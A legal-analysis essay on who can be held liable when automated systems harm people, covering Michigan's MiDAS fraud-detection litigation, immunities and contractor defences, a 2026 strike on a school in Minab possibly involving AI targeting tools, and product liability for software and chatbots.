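Published accounts apply a 93% error rate sometimes to about 22,000 cases and sometimes to more than 60,000. The complaint in *Cahoo* alleged that the state's Auditor General had reviewed 22,427 automatic findings and that over 93% of them involved no fraud. An appeals court relied on the figure in 2019 because judges at that stage had to accept the complaint's allegations. But according to the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, from March 2021, the plaintiffs' lawyer had conceded that the state never produced such a report. The number came from news articles published in 2016 and 2017. The Auditor General did publish an audit in April 2016. The opinion quotes its criticism that the agency did not give people the facts behind its accusations, but quotes no error rate from it.

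The larger number, 67,740, covers a different set of cases. It comes from the state's evidence and counts fraud findings that involved MiDAS, presumably including cases in which staff did part of the work. The plaintiffs argued that at least half of these findings were wrong, which would be about 34,000. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency first estimated that its automatic findings had affected roughly 40,000 people. Applying the 93% to all 67,740 would give about 63,000 false accusations, which none of this evidence supports. The agency seems to have wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, but the 93% figure should be used only for the smaller group, if at all.

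Someone the agency wrongly accused of fraud might still have owed it money. Mendyk conceded misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. She and Cole later signed agreements admitting fraud, which let them clear their debts for about a third of the amount. Lawson held that these admissions might reduce their damages but did not defeat their claim, which was about the procedure.

### Who did what

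Clayton Tierney, a state official, ran the project, and the agency alone controlled the logic trees. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, had the final say over forms and changes to the system, and her name appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, later headed the group that set policy. He testified that he had repeatedly advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice went "unheeded", although it is unclear whether he gave it to Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. He also helped approve the forms and admitted he had not checked whether some of them were lawful.

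CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, helped the agency write its tender, then managed the project from an office on site. The tender required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". To catch more fraud, CSG recommended that the agency spread earnings across weeks when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures, and that it change an office culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. But CSG also recommended that an examiner review the software's decisions, and that the questionnaire make clear that it was about fraud. The agency adopted the advice on earnings but ignored the advice on the questionnaire.

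FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its existing product for the agency. It configured "almost all aspects" of MiDAS, trained the staff, produced letter templates and maintained the system. It also promised that the system would comply with state and federal law. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST employees helped word the forms.

SAS, which also sold Houston its teacher scores, contracted in December 2012 to supply fraud-detection software whose results were meant to feed into MiDAS. It left the case in 2020. According to BSP (2020), the law firm that represented it, the court held that neither SAS nor its software was involved in the injuries the plaintiffs claimed. The plaintiffs therefore had to connect a company's work to those injuries, not just show that it had supplied fraud-detection software to the agency.

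### What the 2018 ruling left

The vendors first tried to end the case by arguing that the court could not decide it without the state. The state was immune from federal suits for damages, so this argument would have protected its suppliers from them too. Lawson replied in the Eastern District of Michigan's 2018 *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions* that a person harmed by several parties may sue any one of them.

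Lawson also held that the vendors could plausibly be state actors, since the contracts suggested that they worked jointly with the agency. CSG had to supervise and mentor state employees, and SAS had to test and maintain its product under the direction of state managers. In January 2022, after the parties had exchanged evidence, he found in the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* that employees of CSG and FAST had worked alongside state staff, used state email addresses and treated Tierney as a supervisor. Lawson added that only the state has traditionally run unemployment benefits, but he had just written that the public function test "plays no role here", so the argument depends on the working relationship.

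The 2018 ruling also dismissed every claim under state tort law. The complaint had accused SAS and FAST of negligent production, breach of warranty and failure to warn, and CSG of negligence. Without those claims, the plaintiffs had to prove a violation of the Constitution. Lawson also dismissed the constitutional claims against twelve individual employees of the vendors, because the complaint gave their job titles but did not describe what each had done. This is an example of the problem of many hands, since people outside a project can usually find out who worked on it long before they can find out who made which decisions.

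After an appeal in 2019, only the claim for denial of procedural due process was left.

### Did the vendors cause it?

In March 2021 Lawson had to decide whether FAST and CSG should face a trial. They had asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants if no reasonable jury could decide for the other side. He therefore had to view the disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favour and was not deciding whether the vendors were liable.

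Section 1983 borrows its causation rules from tort law, whose test has two parts, cause in fact and proximate cause. A defendant's conduct is a cause in fact if the harm would not have happened without it. Proximate cause limits liability, because almost any event has countless causes in fact. Lawson quoted an earlier ruling that this second part is really about "the appropriate scope of liability".

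He found enough evidence that CSG was a cause in fact. In the agency's old system, forms explained the accusation and people made the decisions. He wrote that the agency could not have developed its replacement without CSG's research, advice and management. That seems generous, because the agency might have hired another consultant and ended up with much the same software. The case against CSG is stronger for a narrower harm. If CSG had not recommended spreading earnings, Cole might never have received the notice with 13 identical weeks of wages.

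FAST argued that MiDAS was not a "person" who could be sued under Section 1983. Lawson answered with a line from the 2019 appeal, "MiDAS did not create itself", and pointed out that FAST had built it. FAST had a more serious argument. The agency had decided in 2011, before it began working with FAST, to treat a failure to reply as fraud, so the plaintiffs might have received the same accusations without FAST. Lawson's answer in 2022 was that FAST had still helped to put the policy into effect and maintain it, which does not fully answer the argument. The plaintiffs had a better reply in CSG's complaint that staff were reluctant to find fraud. A harsh rule will probably hurt fewer people if reluctant employees apply it case by case than if software applies it every night.

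On proximate cause, both vendors argued that the agency had made the decisions and that a private company is liable only if it had some control over them. Lawson held that it was enough that a company could foresee officials acting on its work. He relied on a case in which a public defender's office was liable for never requesting a hearing on whether its client could afford court fees, even though a judge had the final say over the fees. He also cited *Warner v. Orange County*, in which a probation department had recommended that a man attend Alcoholics Anonymous, whose meetings had religious content. The department was liable although a judge had imposed the condition, because judges naturally follow a neutral adviser. Lawson thought CSG was in a similar position, since the state had hired it for expertise that state staff lacked.

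The vendors relied on *Lucas v. Ulliance*, in which Michigan suspended doctors' licences after a contractor reported them. The contractor had only passed on information, as its contract required, and had no influence over the suspensions. Lawson found that FAST and CSG had worked much more closely with the state.

Lawson thought FAST's argument on this point was "more compelling" than CSG's, because FAST might have had little control over the agency's policies. But FAST's employees had attended the meetings where the system took shape, and some evidence suggested they had helped draft the forms. FAST also argued that the agency's failure to check the system against federal law had broken the chain of causation. Lawson replied that FAST had agreed to share that job when it promised legal compliance. The plaintiffs could therefore use FAST's promise to the state as evidence, even though they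 had no contract with the company.

The judge's reasoning about CSG is weaker than it looks. In December 2020 he had written that CSG's advice alone might not be enough, because the agency had chosen to accept it, and that even CSG's work as project manager might not amount to proximate cause. Three months later he relied mostly on the advice. He also wrote that CSG had recommended fully automatic decisions, although in December he had found that it advised having an examiner review them. The tender points toward full automation, while the advice favored examiner review, and a jury would have had to decide which mattered more.

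Each plaintiff also had to show causation in their own case. Lawson dismissed the claim of Hyon Pak, the fifth plaintiff, because the agency had sent him the older, clearer questionnaires before MiDAS existed. Pak had answered some of them, and an employee swore that she had decided his case. The other four said they had not received the questionnaires or did not remember reading them, which made it harder to show that bad wording had harmed them. Their most helpful evidence came from the defendants' records, which showed that someone had checked Cahoo's online account 22 times in the year between the questionnaire and the finding. Lawson had already refused to let the case proceed as a class action because the court would have had to find out what notice each person had actually received.

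On Lawson's reasoning, the county's vendor could not avoid liability just because a caseworker approved its recommendation. It sold recommendations to an office that spends a few minutes on each file, and it could foresee that caseworkers would usually accept them. But the claimant would also have to link the vendor to the unfair procedure, not just to the misread payslip, as the Michigan plaintiffs could link FAST to the letters. The developer has a better defence, because it never advised the county and may not know what its model is being used for.

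### Following the customer's instructions

Finally, FAST argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Private companies sued under Section 1983 cannot claim the qualified immunity that protects officials, but the federal appeals court for Michigan lets them argue that they relied on the law as it stood. A trade union had used this defence successfully after collecting fees from non-members under a state law and precedents that the Supreme Court later overturned.

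FAST argued that nothing prohibited automatic decisions at the time. Lawson disagreed, because a Michigan statute then required the agency to designate representatives who "shall promptly examine claims and make a determination of the facts", and software is not a representative. The right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits was also decades old. He added that following orders is no excuse for someone who has reason to question them. As he applied it, the defence covers a company that relied on a law courts later struck down, but not one that relied on its customer's view of what the law allowed.

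That puts a burden on vendors, which would have to read the statutes that govern their customers' decisions. The burden seems fair for FAST, which had promised legal compliance, but Lawson's reasoning on good faith does not depend on that promise. The county's vendor would be safer under a statute like Michigan's because a caseworker officially makes the final decision. If caseworkers approved everything without looking, a claimant could argue that nobody had examined the facts.

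### The appeal and the settlements

Lawson also considered each official's role separately. He dismissed the claims against three supervisors who had worked on debt collection, criminal investigations or bankruptcy files, because nothing showed that they had designed the process or approved the forms. He did not hold Moffett-Massey responsible for the automatic findings, which she had stopped, but he left her role in the forms and logic trees to a jury, along with Geskey's part in approving the forms. Both appealed, claiming qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right.

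The Sixth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for Michigan, ruled for the two supervisors that June. The complaint had described people whose benefits stopped without warning, but the evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost payments that way. The agency had accused them of fraud over benefits they had already received. Its notices gave them 30 days to protest, with several levels of appeal after that, and it took money only months or years later. The majority found no earlier case that would have made it clear to the supervisors that this procedure was inadequate. It did not decide whether the procedure violated the Constitution, and it agreed that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy".

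The dissenting judge thought the loss happened as soon as the agency issued its finding, which announced the debt and the penalty. Everything after that was a chance to undo the loss, so the only protection beforehand was the vague questionnaire. That view seems closer to the plaintiffs' experience, since Cahoo discovered the full debt on her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy. But the majority asked whether the law had been clear enough to warn the two officials, which is a harder test for a plaintiff to meet.

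The majority also pointed out that nobody had shown that either supervisor was responsible for the undelivered letters or the unanswered telephones. It did not dispute that those were the agency's failures.

The claims against FAST and CSG remained pending because companies cannot use qualified immunity. The ruling probably still weakened those claims, since the vendors could now tell a jury that all four plaintiffs had received a chance to appeal before they lost any money. Muyskens (2024) reported in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* that the plaintiffs dropped the case in January 2024. They settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they were pleased, while lawyers for both companies said they would have won at trial. FAST added that the plaintiffs had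 conceded it was not responsible for any of the harm. The case ended without a trial or a final judgment on whether either vendor was liable. Lawson's rulings on causation decided only that a jury could reasonably have found against the vendors, and other courts do not have to follow those rulings.

People also sued the state itself in a 2015 case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which ended in a $20 million settlement in the Michigan Court of Claims, which hears claims against the state. The parties reached the agreement in October 2022, and the court gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the settlement covered about 3,000 people and refunded more than 100% of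 what the agency had wrongly claimed from them. The average was roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The judge, Douglas Shapiro, congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for everyone they could properly represent within limits set by the Michigan Supreme Court.

Those 3,000 people are fewer than one in ten of the 40,000 in the agency's first estimate, though not everyone it accused had money taken. The 3,000 did not have to prove which company had caused which harm. The state legislature provided the money, so Michigan's taxpayers paid for the refunds.

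## Immunities and defences of agencies and contractors

Patti Jo Cahoo and her co-plaintiffs could not sue Michigan for damages in federal court, so their lawsuit over MiDAS named officials and vendors instead. Public bodies, their employees and their contractors have different protections from lawsuits, and companies usually have the weakest.

### What protects the state and its officials

Sovereign immunity means that nobody can sue a government without its consent. It keeps damages claims against American states and their agencies out of federal court, and in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) the Supreme Court held that a state is not a "person" that can be sued under Section 1983. But since *Ex parte Young* (1908), people have been able to sue the official in charge and ask a judge to stop a continuing violation of federal law, which is how the claimants in Idaho could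 get an injunction. The federal government has consented by statute to some claims over its employees' negligence, with exceptions including policy choices and combat.

Counties do not usually have sovereign immunity, although a court may treat a county office as part of the state if it runs a state programme with state money. In *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to give local governments qualified immunity. The claimant can therefore seek damages from the county if she can show that its policy caused the violation. A limit of a few minutes per file looks like a policy, but one caseworker's inattention does not.

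The caseworker has qualified immunity, and the claimant would have to point to a clearly established right to overcome it. The immunity also protects officials from standing trial, so an official who is denied it can usually appeal at once. Such an appeal ended the case against the two Michigan supervisors before it reached a jury.

This protection may be particularly strong when an agency adopts new technology, because few earlier cases will resemble what happened. A lot depends on how a court describes the right. *Goldberg* established a right to proper notice before welfare payments stop in 1970, but when the caseworker approved the recommendation, no case had established a right to be told which figure an AI assistant took from a payslip. The Supreme Court has repeatedly told lower courts not to define rights too generally, which favours the caseworker.

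English law has no equivalent of qualified immunity, and since 1947 people have been able to sue central government over its employees' wrongs much as they would sue a private employer. But an unlawful decision by a public body does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. A British claimant would therefore face fewer immunities than an American one, but might still recover only the payments she was owed.

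### Why contractors' staff get less

In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a Tennessee prisoner said that guards had hurt him by making his restraints too tight. The guards, who worked for a company that ran the prison, asked for the qualified immunity that state guards would have had. The Supreme Court refused by five votes to four. It found no firm tradition of immunity for private guards, and it thought a company had less need of it. The main purpose of the immunity is to stop the fear of lawsuits from making officials timid. A company already risks losing its contract to a competitor if its guards are too timid, and paying damages if they are too rough. Companies can also buy insurance and offer better pay to people who take on the risk.

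Fifteen years later, in *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court unanimously allowed a private lawyer to claim the same immunity. A California city suspected a firefighter of doing building work at home while on sick leave, and hired Steve Filarsky to help question him. On Filarsky's advice, the fire chief ordered the firefighter to bring rolls of insulation out of his house for inspection. The Court noted that governments routinely relied on private people for public work in 1871, when Congress passed Section 1983. It also thought it unfair to leave a temporary helper "holding the bag" when the officials beside him were immune.

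The decisions are compatible because the company in *Richardson* had taken over a large, lengthy task for profit, with little government supervision. A data scientist whom the county hired for three weeks to set up the assistant alongside its own staff would be in a position like Filarsky's, while a vendor with a five-year contract would be closer to the prison company. Vendors' engineers who spend years in a government office, as some did in Michigan, fall between the two.

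The argument about competition holds only if a public body can change suppliers. Houston's school district was able to drop SAS, but Idaho spent years failing to find a new assessment tool. A vendor that is hard to replace faces less pressure from its customer, which is a reason to keep the threat of lawsuits.

### Doing what the government authorised

Contractors have a separate defence when they do what the federal government lawfully told them to do. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and the river washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no power to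 grant that authority.

In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a contractor does not share the government's immunity if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. The Navy had hired an advertising agency to recruit sailors by text message, and allowed it to contact only people who had agreed to receive such messages. Jose Gomez sued under a federal law against unsolicited calls, alleging that he received a text without having agreed to it.

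Contractors still argued that *Yearsley* gave them an immunity like an official's, including a right to avoid trial. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *GEO Group v. Menocal* on 25 February 2026 (text on FindLaw). GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado for the federal government. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued over two policies. One required detainees to clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid them $1 a day for work such as cooking and laundry. The trial judge found that the contract did not require GEO to adopt these policies, and GEO tried to appeal before trial.

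All nine justices agreed that GEO could not appeal immediately. The Court held that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, so a contractor that loses the argument must wait until the case is over to appeal. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that an immunity protects people even when they broke the law, whereas *Yearsley* protects a contractor only because it acted lawfully. The Court did not decide whether GEO's policies were illegal. The timing of appeals still matters to claimants. Menocal was detained in 2014 and sued soon afterwards, and GEO's attempt to appeal was one reason there had still been no trial.

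If a federal agency had bought the county's assistant and lawfully told the vendor to count every payment in a month as regular income, the vendor could use *Yearsley*. If the agency's own regulations forbade that method, the instruction would not be valid and the vendor could be liable for following it, much as FAST could not rely on Michigan's view of the law. No agency authorises a supplier to misread payslips, so for that error the vendor would have to argue that the agency authorised the use of an imperfect system. The judge in GEO's case was unwilling to read permission into a contract that did not mention the conduct. The county's vendor might not be able to use *Yearsley* at all, because that case concerned a federal contractor.

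### Can anyone specify what a model learns?

The government contractor defence covers the design of equipment. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which the U.S. Supreme Court summarised in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash during training, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward, so the company could not have satisfied both the contract and the state law that the father relied on. The Court held in *Boyle* that state law gives way if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

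The defence works fairly well for software with fixed rules. Michigan's agency wrote the logic trees for MiDAS, and a supplier that programmed such rules for a federal agency could point to the document containing them. A trained model has no such document. Nobody wrote a rule that made the county's assistant treat back wages as monthly income. That behaviour came from the training data and the vendor's instructions.

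An agency could instead specify a result, such as 95% accuracy, but under *Boyle* the vendor could still owe a duty under state law. The Court gave the example of a government contract that specifies how much an air conditioner must cool but not how to build it. A state could still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer could comply with both the contract and state law. A vendor could likewise reach 95% accuracy while taking care over irregular wages.

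*Boyle* requires approval, though, and an agency can approve behaviour it could not have specified in advance. Suppose the vendor's tests showed the assistant misreading back wages in one file in eight, and officials read the results and bought it anyway because every alternative was slower. The agency would then have decided to accept that flaw, and a lawsuit over it would challenge the government's judgement. Approval from an official who had not read the test report would not help the vendor much, since lower courts have generally required more than a rubber stamp.

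This argument would rarely protect the developer of a general-purpose model. In *Boyle*, the Court said that if an official ordered a stock helicopter by its model number, the government would have no real interest in how the hatch opened. An agency that subscribes to a model sold to everyone is in much the same position. The developer would have a better claim to the defence for a version it trained to an agency's requirements.

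Conformity is simple to check for a hatch but not for a statistical system. If the contract requires 95% accuracy and the assistant achieves it, the vendor can argue that all of the assistant's mistakes conform to the contract. A court might well answer that the agency approved an accuracy rate, not this particular error, and then ask whether anyone had measured errors on back wages. The vendor must also prove that the model that read the payslip was the version officials had tested, since the developer may have revised it after the test. To use the defence, a vendor would need to keep the tested version or have the agency test and approve each new one.

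The duty to warn matters most to the agency. The Court included it because contractors might otherwise keep quiet about risks, since a warning could lose them the contract and silence would bring no liability. A general notice that the model can make mistakes probably isn't enough, because the agency already knows that. The agency lacks the developer's own test results, other customers' complaints, and information about the conditions in which errors become common, such as scanned documents or several payments on one page. The developer can share all of this without revealing its code or training data.

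This duty has two gaps. The developer usually deals with the vendor, so a warning may never reach the agency. And under *Boyle* a supplier must disclose only what it actually knew, so a company that never tests its model on benefits files has nothing to disclose. An agency can close the second gap only by requiring those tests.

The defence is also narrower than contractors sometimes suggest. It displaces state tort law but not constitutional claims, and because it rests on the federal government's interests, a county's vendor could not normally use it. Courts have disagreed about whether it covers civilian equipment.

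### A contractor's carelessness in a war zone

*Hencely*, decided on 22 April 2026, concerned whether war gives contractors broader protection. The Army required Fluor, which ran services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, to hire as many Afghans as possible. One of its Afghan workers, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative. In 2016 he built a bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job, walked around unescorted for nearly an hour and blew himself up, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army's investigators mainly blamed Fluor, because its contract required it to keep workers like Nayeb in constant view.

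Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, reasoning that state law could not apply to contractors working under military command in combat. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that this was wrong where the government had "neither ordered nor authorized" the contractor's conduct. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that even if the federal interest in combat can displace state law, it does so only when the contractor's conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own. The Court assumed that Fluor had departed from its instructions, as Hencely and the Army said, and sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor was negligent.

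Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone and that the trial would inevitably examine military decisions. Fluor had already said it would blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. Lawyers might question commanders and ask for sensitive documents. Fluor could also have to pay for all of Hencely's losses even if the Army was partly at fault, because Hencely cannot sue the Army.

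The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* notes that the decision also displaces the broader tests that other appeals courts had used, and that Congress could step in. Working for the military is therefore not in itself a defence for an AI supplier. A company that skipped a test its contract required would be in Fluor's position.

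### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war the United States and Israel launched against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported at least 175 deaths. At least 120 of the dead were children.

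American forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract, according to the Air Force Times. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as a program that combines intelligence and lets staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It also draws on language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

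Nobody has published an official finding about what Maven or Claude contributed to this strike, and press accounts conflict. The Decoder repeats reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. In Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that Claude apparently played no decisive role. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, which it could have done without Claude because it contains much other software.

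The accounts agree more about the intelligence. Futurism relays a New York Times report that, according to a preliminary military finding, officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The school stood on a military base, but satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor. An analyst had noted the changes years earlier, but others missed the note because it was in a system that did not connect to the targeting system, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased review who blamed old imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats this report, but its headline overstates it, since AI was one of several causes cited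 and the Pentagon had announced nothing.

The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and has interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold the results until after the November elections. The results were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). More than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven picked the school. The Senate Armed Services Committee later voted to restrict Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he released the findings, according to Amnesty International USA.

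None of the organisations involved has accepted blame. President Trump first blamed Iran, and later said the strike was under investigation and had not been "on purpose". Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses of Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not know what part the model played, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*. Amnesty quotes him as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude". That may well be true, but the county's vendor could say the same about the caseworker. Amodei's statement does not establish what the officer could have checked, or how much time the officer had.

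The families have almost no claim against the United States. The federal statute that permits negligence suits excludes claims that arise from combat in time of war, from policy judgements or in a foreign country, and any one of these exceptions might be enough to bar their claims. Individual officers are no easier to sue. If an officer is sued for negligence, the government takes the officer's place as defendant and then relies on its own immunity. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to allow a constitutional damages claim over a border agent's shooting of a boy who was on the Mexican side of the border.

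Palantir has no immunity of its own, but an earlier case is discouraging for anyone who might sue it. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Families sued the government and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims, reasoning that suppliers owe no duty of care to people whom the military kills in combat.

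*Hencely* weakens that reasoning, because the Court rejected the idea that combat alone displaces state law. The families' prospects would now depend on what they blamed. If they argued that the school should never have been a target, they would be challenging the military's decision, and a court would probably dismiss the claim. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), another appeals court refused to consider whether a missile strike on a Sudanese medicine factory had been a mistake. The families would do better with a claim about the product, for example that Maven displayed an old record without its date, or failed to flag a conflict between two sources. If the Pentagon had not asked for that, the claim would resemble the one about the air conditioner. If officials had reviewed and accepted the feature, Palantir could rely on *Boyle*.

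The claim against Anthropic would be weaker on the facts, though the contractor defence would perhaps be less of an obstacle. A general-purpose model is like the stock helicopter in *Boyle*, so Anthropic could probably not say that the government had specified Claude's behaviour. But the families would first have to show that Claude contributed to the choice of this site, and Anthropic's own chief executive cannot say whether it did. The evidence is presumably classified, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep it out of court. A judge might also have to apply Iranian law, since many states use the law of the place where the injury happened.

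Other cases are under way. Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) reports that Iran has submitted evidence to courts in those countries, but Press TV is Iranian state media and the other coverage does not confirm the claim. Families also testified at a first civil hearing in Tehran, according to Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026). International law generally protects a state from foreign lawsuits over what its armed forces do in war, so the United States is unlikely to pay any judgment against it. In December an Iranian-American organisation and eight bereaved Iranians asked a US court to declare the war unconstitutional, according to Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault Unconstitutional* (2026). American judges have usually declined to decide such questions.

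After the Vincennes case, compensation came through diplomacy. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the two governments reached a settlement that included $61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families. Iran had relied on a 1955 treaty that gave the court jurisdiction. The United States has since withdrawn from that treaty, but it could still choose to pay compensation in a future case.

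### Who is left to sue

Supporters of these protections worry that fear of liability would harm public work. An official who could lose her savings over any disputed decision might avoid deciding, or make only safe decisions. The retired officers whom Alito quotes argued that a contractor in a war zone would have to weigh a commander's orders against what a jury might think years later. Suppliers can also raise prices. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that defence contractors are likely to reconsider their risks and pricing after *Hencely*. If they raise prices to cover damages, the government still pays for those damages, but a few years earlier and with a profit margin added.

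The concern about prices is less persuasive than the concern about timid officials. An agency can learn from a higher price that a product is risky, and it ought to know that before it buys. Where the government chose the dangerous feature, *Boyle* and *Yearsley* already protect the supplier.

The case against immunity is clearest when several protections apply to the same harm. Hencely could not sue the Army, so if the appeals court's decision had stood, he could have sued nobody, although the Army had found that a contractor's carelessness was the main cause. The VFW (2026), a veterans' organisation, welcomed the overturning of that decision because it restored a way for injured soldiers to hold contractors accountable. The families in Minab are in a worse position because their only plausible defendants are companies that can blame the military for the decision, and the military holds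 the evidence.

Alito's complaint that Fluor might pay for the Army's mistakes also has some merit. When one party is immune, another can end up paying the whole cost, even if its share of the fault is small. That is unfair to contractors, but making them immune as well would move the cost to the victim, who was not at fault.

Congress has sometimes found a better arrangement, in which the injured person sues the United States instead of the employee or contractor. The Court in *Hencely* mentions statutes that do this for staff at certain federally funded health centres and for contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme. The doctor or contractor can work without fear of ruin, and the victim still has a defendant who can pay. Congress could do the same for AI suppliers, provided that the government could recover the money from a supplier that had hidden a known danger. Otherwise suppliers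 would lose their reason to disclose known dangers.

The county's claimant is better off than the families in Minab, because the county has no sovereign immunity and its vendor has no qualified immunity and most likely cannot use the defences in *Boyle* and *Yearsley*. Without these protections, the vendor would have to defend itself under ordinary negligence and product liability law.

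## Product liability, negligence and agency law

Anyone whom a company injures can sue it in tort without having a contract with it and without showing that it acted for the state. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that the company was careless. In a product liability claim, she has to prove that it sold something defective, and in principle the care it took is no defence. Agency law offers another route where a statute puts duties on an institution and on anyone who acts for it. (The Michigan plaintiffs tried tort claims against the vendors too, but the judge dismissed them early.)

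### Is software a product?

American courts developed product liability for things like cars and power tools, and a claim fails if the thing that caused the harm is not a product. In a 2019 case about a risk score, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey explained that a product is defective under New Jersey law if it departs from its maker's own specifications, lacks adequate warnings or has a bad design. Customers of an AI system usually get much the same software, so complaints about it are normally about design or warnings.

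*June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (Krause, 2020) concerned the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that helps New Jersey judges estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for the formula after a man whom a court had released days earlier allegedly murdered her son. The trial judge dismissed her claim, and a federal appeals court agreed. Judge Krause explained that the usual American definition of a product covers "tangible personal property distributed commercially" and sufficiently similar items. The court held that nobody had distributed the formula commercially and that information, guidance and recommendations are not products. It also thought that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise free-speech problems.

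A vendor would cite *Rodgers*, but the decision does not bind other courts, and Rodgers never contested the point about commercial distribution. A company that sells subscriptions to public bodies could not rely on that point. The trial judge also said that the score "merely informs" a judge's decision, according to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), the foundation's own account. He thought Rodgers had not plausibly connected the score to the murder, and the appeals court did not decide that question.

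Older cases had already distinguished information from tools. A federal appeals court in California ruled in 1991 that a mushroom encyclopaedia was not a product, although two readers who trusted it needed liver transplants. The same court had treated aeronautical charts as products, because a pilot uses a chart much as he uses a compass. It suggested that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. The county's assistant is closer to the chart, because nobody reads it for its ideas.

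An important ruling on language models is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that its output was protected speech. The judge let most of the case proceed and declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025), the judge treated the app as a product insofar as the alleged defects lay in its design and not in the ideas it expressed.

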